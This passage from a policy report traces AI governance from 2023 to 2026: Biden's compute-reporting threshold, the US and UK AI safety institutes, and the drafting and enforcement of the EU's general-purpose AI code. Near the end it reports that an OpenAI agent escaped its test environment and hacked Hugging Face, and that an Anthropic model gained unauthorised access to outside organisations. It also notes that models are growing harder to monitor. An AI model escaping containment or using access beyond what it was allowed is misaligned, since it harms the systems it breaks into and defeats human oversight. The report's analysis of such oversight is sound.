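A common rule of thumb makes it possible to check whether a model crosses the line. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

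That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the developer would have nothing to report. Meta's largest Llama model of July 2024 was about this size. The same model would cross the threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens, and a trillion-parameter model would cross it at about 17 trillion.

The threshold was high enough to exclude, as far as outsiders could tell, the models people were using in October 2023, but low enough to cover the next generation. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so this measure is convenient for a reporting rule. It is a less reliable guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

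According to a second article in Fortune (2023), the government could sue companies that withheld their test results. But the order gave officials no power to stop a release, however bad the results were. Buchanan said the order made companies show they were testing and did not limit what they could develop.

### Were the tasks finished on time?

The agencies' part of the order was much longer. Stanford HAI, which followed the order line by line, lists 150 requirements in *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. Most of the deadlines fell between 90 and 365 days after signing, and those on safety and security came first. For example, agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and write guidance on discrimination by health-care algorithms. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that nine agencies assessed the risks of AI in every critical infrastructure sector in the first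 90 days.

The White House said that agencies had finished all the work then due under the AI executive order on time, first at 90 days (Government Executive, *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says*, 2024) and again at six months (Axios, 2024). In December 2024 Buchanan put the completion rate for the whole order at 100 per cent.

Independent evidence covers only part of the year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) found swift progress at 90 days. But the institute relied on public information and last updated the task statuses in its tracker in June 2024, before the final deadlines.

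Whether the national security memorandum was on time depends on what counts as finished. In June 2024 Buchanan said that it was due on 26 July, but Biden did not sign it until October. The order had asked only for a proposed memorandum to reach the president within 270 days, so the perfect record can still be correct. Many other tasks also called for a plan, a report or a draft for public comment. Officials could meet those deadlines by writing a document, which is easier than getting people to act on it.

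Even so, the result was unusual. The research group Stanford RegLab had found weak and inconsistent implementation of two earlier executive orders on AI and a 2020 act of Congress. Pressure from the chief of staff's office probably helped, as did hiring. Buchanan later estimated that agencies hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build their AI capacity.

### The US AI Safety Institute

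The order directed NIST, the standards agency, to write guidelines on testing AI but did not mention a new institute. The Commerce Department set one up inside NIST in November 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly left the White House to become its first director. Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that Kelly was building a strong team to develop standards and tests. The team included Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the now-standard method of training language models on human ratings of their answers. A consortium of companies, universities and advocacy groups advised on testing and watermarking, according to GZERO Media.

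The institute could not compel companies to do anything, but in June 2024 Buchanan explained how its work might influence legal requirements. The institute would publish guidance on testing, such as how to check whether a model makes biological weapons easier to develop, and Commerce would base its compulsory questions under the Defense Production Act on that guidance. A researcher in a purely technical post could thus have influenced what companies had to tell the government. The institute published draft guidance on the misuse of models in July, but the order had less than six months left, which was too little time to show whether the arrangement worked.

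Voluntary testing produced results sooner. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before their release. In December Buchanan said the institute's work had included an OpenAI system released only days earlier. He said engineers at the companies welcomed the help because the government knew far more than they did about subjects such as biology. In November the institute also brought similar bodies from abroad to San Francisco for the first meeting of a ten-member network.

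These agreements went further than the 2023 commitments, since government staff could now examine a model themselves instead of reading the developer's report. But more than a year after seven companies promised in July 2023 to share information with governments, only two of them had signed up for testing.

### The national security memorandum

A national security memorandum resembles an executive order but deals with defence, intelligence and related matters. Buchanan said that this one started from the unusual fact that private companies had paid for frontier AI. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could influence how they developed. Officials had neither advantage with frontier AI.

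The memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and prohibited certain uses. It offered companies help protecting their work from foreign spies, and made the AI Safety Institute their main government contact for voluntary testing. It also told Buchanan's own office to study how to supply data centres with enough electricity. He joked that the staff had given themselves this task. The study led to an order on AI infrastructure, which Biden signed in his last days as president.

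One speaker at the CSIS event thought the memorandum and the 2023 order could have come from different administrations, because the memorandum put much more emphasis on speed. Buchanan replied that the same people had written both. He argued that safety rules help a technology spread, as they did with railways, where trains became faster once companies and the government agreed on standards. The Biden administration had little time to test this view with the memorandum. Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that the president signed it in October "and then we were all out by January".

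### What the critics said

Some Republicans and business groups thought the administration was stretching the Defense Production Act. They argued that Congress wrote it in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied, not to let officials question software companies about commercial products. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a conservative opinion piece in The Federalist, made a broader complaint, accusing Biden of turning NIST, a neutral agency, into a weapon for overregulating AI before it reached the market.

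Buchanan replied that the order limited nobody's research and that the reporting requirement affected only the top few developers. He called the requirement the closest the administration came to regulation. Asking for information is a mild use of a law that also lets the government make companies fill its orders before those of other customers. It is harder to say whether commercial AI models were connected closely enough to national defence for the law to apply, and no court ruled on this before Trump revoked the order.

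The investor Marc Andreessen alleged that senior White House staff told him in May 2024 they would restrict AI to two or three large companies under government control, with no room for start-ups. Buchanan, who met Andreessen once, remembered discussing start-ups and competition but did not directly confirm or deny that anyone had said this. He pointed to the order's long section on competition and to a July 2024 government report, which found no evidence yet to justify restricting models whose weights anyone can download. The published policy supports him, but it can't show what someone said in a private meeting.

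Other critics, mostly on the left, thought the White House was listening too much to the companies and paying too little attention to the harm AI was already doing. Labour and civil rights groups pressed it on this before the order came out. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, raised the use of facial recognition by police and at the border. The technology's errors, which differ between racial groups, had contributed to mistaken arrests.

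The order responded to these concerns with sections on civil rights, workers, health care and housing, and Buchanan said that relatively little of it dealt with national security. But security tasks had the earliest deadlines, and the only new reporting duties for AI developers covered the most powerful models and the computing behind them. The critics were wrong to suggest that the White House ignored everyday harms, but it did use its strongest powers on other risks. This was partly because anti-discrimination law already applied to decisions made with AI, as Buchanan often said, whereas no law specifically addressed frontier models.

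The complaint that enforcement was weak is the hardest to answer, and Buchanan largely accepted it. He told the Washington AI Network that the government had no legal authority to make companies publicly disclose their training data, use watermarks, or make their AI systems more secure. He said it was ultimately up to Congress to decide what the government could compel.

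## What did Britain gain by hiring frontier AI researchers in 2023?

While Biden's staff were collecting promises from AI companies, the British government was hiring people who could test the companies' models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the Foundation Models Taskforce in the spring of 2023. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has never had the power to make a company do anything, so its influence depends on what its researchers find and whether ministers listen.

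### A start-up inside a ministry

The taskforce began with £100 million, according to *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), which the London AI company Conjecture wrote to advise the new body. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to build "God-like AI". He started in June and reported to both Sunak and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, whereas the head of such a small unit would normally reach the prime minister only through a minister. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office and knew how to get things done in the civil service.

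In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government", but added that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The science department's top official still answered for its spending, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Recruits had to follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on taking jobs after leaving government. The taskforce therefore probably moved quickly at first because of the prime minister's interest more than any formal exemptions, much as Biden's executive order moved quickly because his chief of staff cared about it.

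Hogarth also recruited an advisory board that included AI researchers and security officials. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the American institute, served alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. This gave the security services a stake in the work well before the institute added "security" to its name.

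### From one researcher to thirty

When Hogarth arrived, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join that April. The table shows how the team grew. The 2023 figures come from the first progress report and a second that the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published seven weeks later. The 2024 figures come from Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, and the AI Safety Institute's update that spring.

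| Date | Size of the research team | Leading recruits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher with 3 years' experience | Nitarshan Rajkumar, already in post |
| September 2023 | 50 years' combined experience | Yarin Gal (Oxford), David Krueger (Cambridge) |
| October 2023 | 150 years' combined experience | Jade Leung (OpenAI), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind), Chris Summerfield (Oxford) |
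| Spring 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers | Leung becomes chief technology officer |

Combined years of experience can make a team look stronger than it is. One professor can add more to the total than several younger engineers who will do most of the testing, and the total doesn't show how many days a week anyone works. Gal kept his Oxford post while serving as research director, and Krueger was helping to plan research before a summit. If the 23 researchers on the team in February 2024 had the same 150 years of combined experience as the team in October 2023, they averaged about six and a half years each. Even so, hardly any government had a team like this at the time. Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. By December 2025 the government was calling the institute's testing team the largest of its kind in any government (UK government's *Inaugural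 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

The first recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations concerned with AI safety: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hogarth later found that researchers around San Francisco had been urging people they knew to join. Like the Horizon fellowship, Britain recruited largely from a community that already worried about frontier models, but in Britain the state chose and paid the recruits. Chowdhury and Summerfield, who studied AI's effects on society, broadened the group somewhat.

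### Why they came

Hogarth said the hardest part of the job was persuading researchers to join. The taskforce could not match companies' pay, he wrote, but it could "compete on mission". It offered researchers a place on the first G7 government team able to evaluate frontier models.

But many public bodies have a worthy mission and still can't fill their technical posts, so the other attractions probably mattered more. One was early access to models, which several large companies promised the British government in June 2023. The taskforce named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as the ones its researchers could expect to work with. Academics who wanted to study an unreleased model usually had to take a job at the company that made it, but the government could now let researchers study several companies' models while remaining independent of them all.

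Some of the computing power that Britain offered researchers had not been built yet. The prime minister's data science team helped provide what they needed immediately, while the government was paying for Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer in Bristol with thousands of specialised chips. The AI Security Institute now advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This matters to researchers because some safety experiments, such as large studies of a model's inner workings, are impossible on a university budget.

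The timing also helped. ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of heads of government, and Sunak was to host the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The date gave recruits a reason to join immediately and officials a reason to clear obstacles. On the first day, the team's researchers were to give ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Foreign ministers would be watching, which was unusual for a team little more than four months old.

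A government can buy computers or offer secondments in any year, but it would find it hard to reproduce the timing of 2023, when the public was discovering AI just as the prime minister needed experts for a summit.

### Pay and hiring rules

The institute later gained more freedom in how it hired. In 2024 it asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help because the institute's candidates were among the most sought-after people in their fields and had expectations about how employers would recruit them, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Gal, Krueger and Leung had already joined by then, so this help can't explain the institute's first hiring successes.

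The changes let the AI Security Institute hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. Its interviewers don't insist on the rigid answer format that many government departments use. The institute has also advertised a research post outside the standard pay framework for government digital jobs, saying the job required deep knowledge of frontier AI.

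This has narrowed the pay gap without closing it. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered the institute's director £100,000 to £162,500 a year. The top of that range is roughly $200,000, close to what a senior Horizon fellow in Washington earns. The director could therefore earn less than a researcher two or three levels down at a company whose models the institute tests.

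### What the institute has produced

The institute mainly tests models, often before their public release. It evaluated more than 30 between November 2023 and December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the first public analysis of these tests, found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

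Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate it nearly triples in a year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8), so an annual report is badly out of date before the next one appears. The AI Security Institute has therefore also published shorter studies. In 2026 it compared leading closed models with "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that the best open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Ministers can use this gap to estimate how long the country has to prepare once a closed model acquires a dangerous cyber skill.

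It is harder to tell whether testing has made the models safer. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) cite the science department's annual report in crediting the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, also reported that the institute's testing had found a large number. Narayan had said in December 2025 that the aim was to fix such flaws before a system came into wide use. But a count of flaws doesn't show how serious they were, how many the companies fixed in time, or how many the companies' own testers would have found anyway. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested for the trends report, and companies' safeguards were improving unevenly. Its testers have probably made some attacks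 harder without making any leading model secure.

The evidence for the institute's software is easier to check because anyone can download it. Inspect, which the institute released in 2024, lets testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results consistently. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including in the United States. A common tool makes it easier for one team to repeat another's test. It also gives its British developers some influence over how other countries measure AI.

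MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised a briefing in which the institute argued that low-budget tests may underestimate what a model can do. An AI agent with more computing power can make more attempts at a task or work on it for longer. If testers stop it early to save money, they may judge a model harmless even though a well-funded attacker could use it to do damage. The institute has an obvious interest in making this argument to the Treasury, but it published results showing that higher limits changed the abilities it measured.

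### A letter to the prime minister

The clearest case of the institute's influence on a prime minister came in November 2026. Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, asked it to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. While "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. They added that no reliable evidence showed existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

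Burnham read out their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. He also promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and gave the institute the job of publishing proposed standards for countries to discuss.

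Here a prime minister repeated a technical team's judgement almost unaltered, which is rare, but that doesn't prove the letter caused the announcements. A cyberattack, probably assisted by AI, had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already open. The institute contributed people inside government who could explain the problem, and whose assessment the prime minister could cite without relying on the companies' word.

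By December 2025 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

### Seventeen days without new models

The companies' promises of access have never been legally binding. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the companies were American and Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to the British testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

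The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October the British government confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

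A gap of 17 days did little lasting damage, but a longer one would remove much of the institute's purpose and make recruitment harder, since access to unreleased models is among the main things it can offer that a university can't. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on this access by helping to set requirements for British testing firms and doing more research on how to verify companies' claims. Those are sensible additions, but neither would let the institute tell ministers what an upcoming model can do.

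British legislation could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later the institute still has no legal right to see a model. In October 2026 ministers were considering whether to deal with some AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. They were looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Such reporting could be useful after something goes wrong at a hospital, but it would not replace testing a model before release. Even a full AI law might not have helped in September, because an American company would still have been reluctant to defy the White House for the sake of British customers.

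### People who move between the institute and the companies

The institute tests models made by its researchers' former employers. Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind, and the people they manage could later work for either company. A tester who hopes for a job at a company might be reluctant to embarrass it. But a company may want to hire a tester known for finding serious flaws, and former employees know where to look for problems. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger without knowing who left and what they were testing at the time, and Hogarth's progress reports named only the researchers who joined.

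Civil service rules cover such moves, and ministers have asked whether the rules still work. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of the restrictions on jobs that senior officials and special advisers take after leaving government, and recommended ways to modernise them. But many of the institute's researchers are not senior civil servants, and they may know more about an unreleased model than their superiors do.

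The government has its own ties to the companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a biosecurity laboratory that OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the government is now accepting help from companies whose products it tests and whose cooperation it needs.

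### What changed in February 2025, and what survived the election

Labour took over from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute, but renamed it on 14 February 2025. That day Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

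The change was a loss for people who wanted the government to study discrimination by AI systems, but much less of one for people mainly worried about catastrophic risks. The institute continued to examine whether models might escape human control, the subject of its 2026 letter. It also continued some work on society, including a study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*.

Several things helped the institute survive the election. Its staff were mostly civil servants, who did not leave with Sunak. It belonged to an existing department and needed no new law to continue. Labour did not object to its purpose, having campaigned for stricter rules on frontier models than the Conservatives wanted. A new minister who closed it would also have lost access to unreleased models just as they were becoming more important. The new name then let Labour present the institute as part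 of its own programme.

Labour's agreement probably mattered most, so the election was not a severe test. No government has yet come to power promising to abolish the institute. But its support crosses party lines. Henry de Zoete, who signed the 2026 letter as a director, had advised Sunak on AI, and Burnham's government has given the institute more work and more money.

### Compared with the American institute

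The British and American institutes were similar at first. Both took their names in November 2023, sat inside government departments, hired respected safety researchers and relied on companies to cooperate. By late 2026 the British one was expanding, while the American one had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported.

The British institute reports an annual budget of £66 million (roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound), more than eight times the American body's $10 million. In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million without saying over how many years. If it spreads that evenly over three years on top of the existing budget, Britain will spend about £106 million a year, nearly fourteen times the American figure.

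Britain's spending has given it researchers, computing power and a steady flow of published results, but no authority over the companies, most of which are American. The US government could interrupt British testing with a request, even while the US testing body was struggling to keep a director.

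## How did independent experts write the EU's code for general-purpose AI?

In September 2024, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, who had helped build the British institute, joined 11 other outside experts in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but it explains duties that companies must meet under the EU's AI Act.

### What the Act left open

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce the risks, test the models, protect them from attack and report serious incidents.

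The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold.

The Act does not list the dangers a developer must look for, or specify how thorough a test has to be, who should run it, or when a model is too dangerous to release. Legislators left these questions to a code, which the Act required the AI Office, a new unit of the European Commission, to have written within nine months.

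The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave the drafting to independent chairs and vice-chairs, because someone had to combine highly technical comments from people who disagreed. The office, then only a few months old, probably also wanted to benefit from the reputation of well-known scientists and to produce a text that neither the companies nor their critics could easily dismiss as the other side's work.

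### Thirteen experts without pay

Academics and other independent experts had until 25 August 2024 to apply. The AI Office looked for expertise, the ability to manage a large discussion, and independence. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the code. According to the call, the Office "might" publish the declarations.

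The posts were unpaid but required weekly work, with some intensive periods, over at least seven months. This favoured professors, doctoral students and staff of grant-funded institutes, whose employers could spare them. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced the Commission's list of appointees.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (AI researcher), Alexander Peukert (copyright lawyer) | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
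| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical ways to reduce risks | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Companies' internal governance | Marietje Schaake (former member of the European Parliament) | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

The three groups on systemic risk included several people who already worked on the dangers of frontier models. Bengio had advised the British taskforce. Privitera was the lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety. Anderljung had been deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British group that Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three influential members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of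 the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

### Four versions in eight months

Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including AI companies, trade associations, campaigners, copyright holders and academics. The Office received almost 430 responses to a consultation before the chairs wrote the first draft. After each draft, the working groups met online, where participants could comment, question the chairs and answer polls. They could also send written comments, usually within about two weeks. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

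The chairs had very little time to revise the code. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out on 19 December. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, or about 17 for each day between the two dates (354 ÷ 21). They also had to meet national governments and MEPs in those weeks. The Commission described the chairs' general priorities, such as adding detail and keeping duties in proportion to a developer's size, but did not show which comments had changed which lines.

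The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late. The final text was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), 23 days before the duties it explained were set to apply.

Unlike Biden's executive order, the code has a public drafting history, with four published versions. Both safety researchers and civil-rights groups cared about the list of systemic risks that every developer of the most advanced models must assess, so it is the best provision to follow across those versions.

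| Version | Form of the text | Risks every such developer had to assess |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 22 measures, with many open questions | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| December 2024 | Commitments and measures, with sample indicators | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
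| March 2025 | 2 commitments for general-purpose models and 16 more for the most advanced | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| July 2025 | 3 chapters, with 10 safety and security commitments | The same four, plus any others that a required search turns up |

The chairs kept loss of control in the code throughout drafting, although some people in industry regarded it as speculative. The final text defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers who use the code to comply with the Act must assess this risk, which had previously appeared mostly in research papers and voluntary company policies.

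In December the chairs removed the separate entry for automated AI research, although it remained among the abilities developers had to consider. In March they moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, and in July they partly reversed this. Developers now have to search for additional systemic risks, starting from broad categories that include threats to fundamental rights, but they decide whether the risks they find are systemic.

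The provisions on outside testing had a similar history. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) included a measure on independent expert assessment of risks and safeguards. The March version called for outside assessment before release, with exceptions. The July version kept the requirement but lets a company skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. If few evaluators count as qualified, the second exception could apply in most cases. The AI Office has since held a workshop on what qualifications and independence evaluators need and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

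### What the safety and security chapter requires

The chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and is organised around a model's life cycle. The developer first writes a framework explaining how it will manage risks and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, the developer identifies the systemic risks and studies them through tests, expert judgement and information about similar models. It then compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk is above the limit, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

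Before release, the developer normally sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must also protect the model's weights from thieves and disloyal employees, make named people responsible for each risk, and give staff a safe way to raise concerns. It must report a serious incident within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights, and ten days for a death.

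Much of this resembles what companies promised the White House in 2023, except that a regulator can now check on the companies. But the code has a large gap, because developers set their own limits for acceptable risk and do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. The Office can challenge a weak limit, but only if it has enough expertise to recognise one.

### Who signed, and who refused

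The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signing reduces a company's paperwork and clarifies what regulators expect. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list.

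Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which imposed the heaviest duties. It said that other parts of the Act and code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. xAI already had its own safety policy, whereas the copyright chapter affected the data it trained on.

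Meta rejected the whole code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported.

### Complaints from both directions

Meta's complaint has some basis. The Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk, but its binding articles don't require outsiders to do the testing. An explanatory recital mentions independent testing only "as appropriate". The chairs answered in the first draft that the Act's provisions were their main guide to what the code should cover. They also had to turn vague duties into specific ones, and almost any specific instruction will go beyond the words of a law that requires an "adequate" level of protection. Companies could still comply with the Act in other ways.

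Campaigners had the opposite complaint. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs while everyone else competed for a few minutes in a crowded online meeting. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the workshops on the grounds that the code mainly addressed developers. The AI Office promised to share minutes with all participants, which would let critics see what companies had argued but not respond during the workshops.

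This unequal access may have affected the code, though the drafts didn't change entirely in the companies' favor. The chairs reduced the number of safety commitments and added exceptions, but they kept provisions on loss of control, outside testing and incident reports.

MEPs who had negotiated the Act were angriest about discrimination. In March 2025 a group of them wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, that making the assessment of discrimination risks voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic. The chairs had tied their list of risks to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits that definition awkwardly, because a small, old model can discriminate in hiring. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the MEPs could reasonably reply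 that a model used by hundreds of millions of people can discriminate on a scale that a small one can't. The July compromise drew on both readings of the definition.

The US government also objected to the draft code, in a letter that its mission to the EU sent to the Commission and several European governments, Bloomberg reported in April 2025. The final text kept the main safety duties, so the letter did not achieve its stated aim, though it may have made the drafters more cautious. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that the Parliament's working group on the Act acknowledged considerable pressure on the drafting from lobbying and geopolitics, but thought the result balanced the concerns of industry and civil society.

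### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

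The EU weakened some other parts of the Act before they took effect. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, but developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

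The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes that the Office had been very cooperative until then. He says it now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

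By then it had a serious case to deal with. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published the blog post before notifying the EU.

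Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

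Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts models used only for research and development before they go on the market. Under the code's safety chapter, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it explains. If the lawyers are right, a company could breach the code's standards during testing without breaking the Act. The exemption seems hard to defend as policy when the test reached other people's computers.

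There is little public evidence of how well companies are complying. OpenAI's notification and the companies' voluntary documents show that they take the Office seriously, but companies send their most detailed reports under the code to the Office in confidence. Outsiders therefore can't score the companies' compliance as researchers did for the White House commitments.

Three civil-society groups, two MEPs and several researchers argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and wanted the Commission to be ready to move on from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market (summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.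 Critics within the EU have also complained that enforcement is too slow and lacks resources (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### The scientific panel

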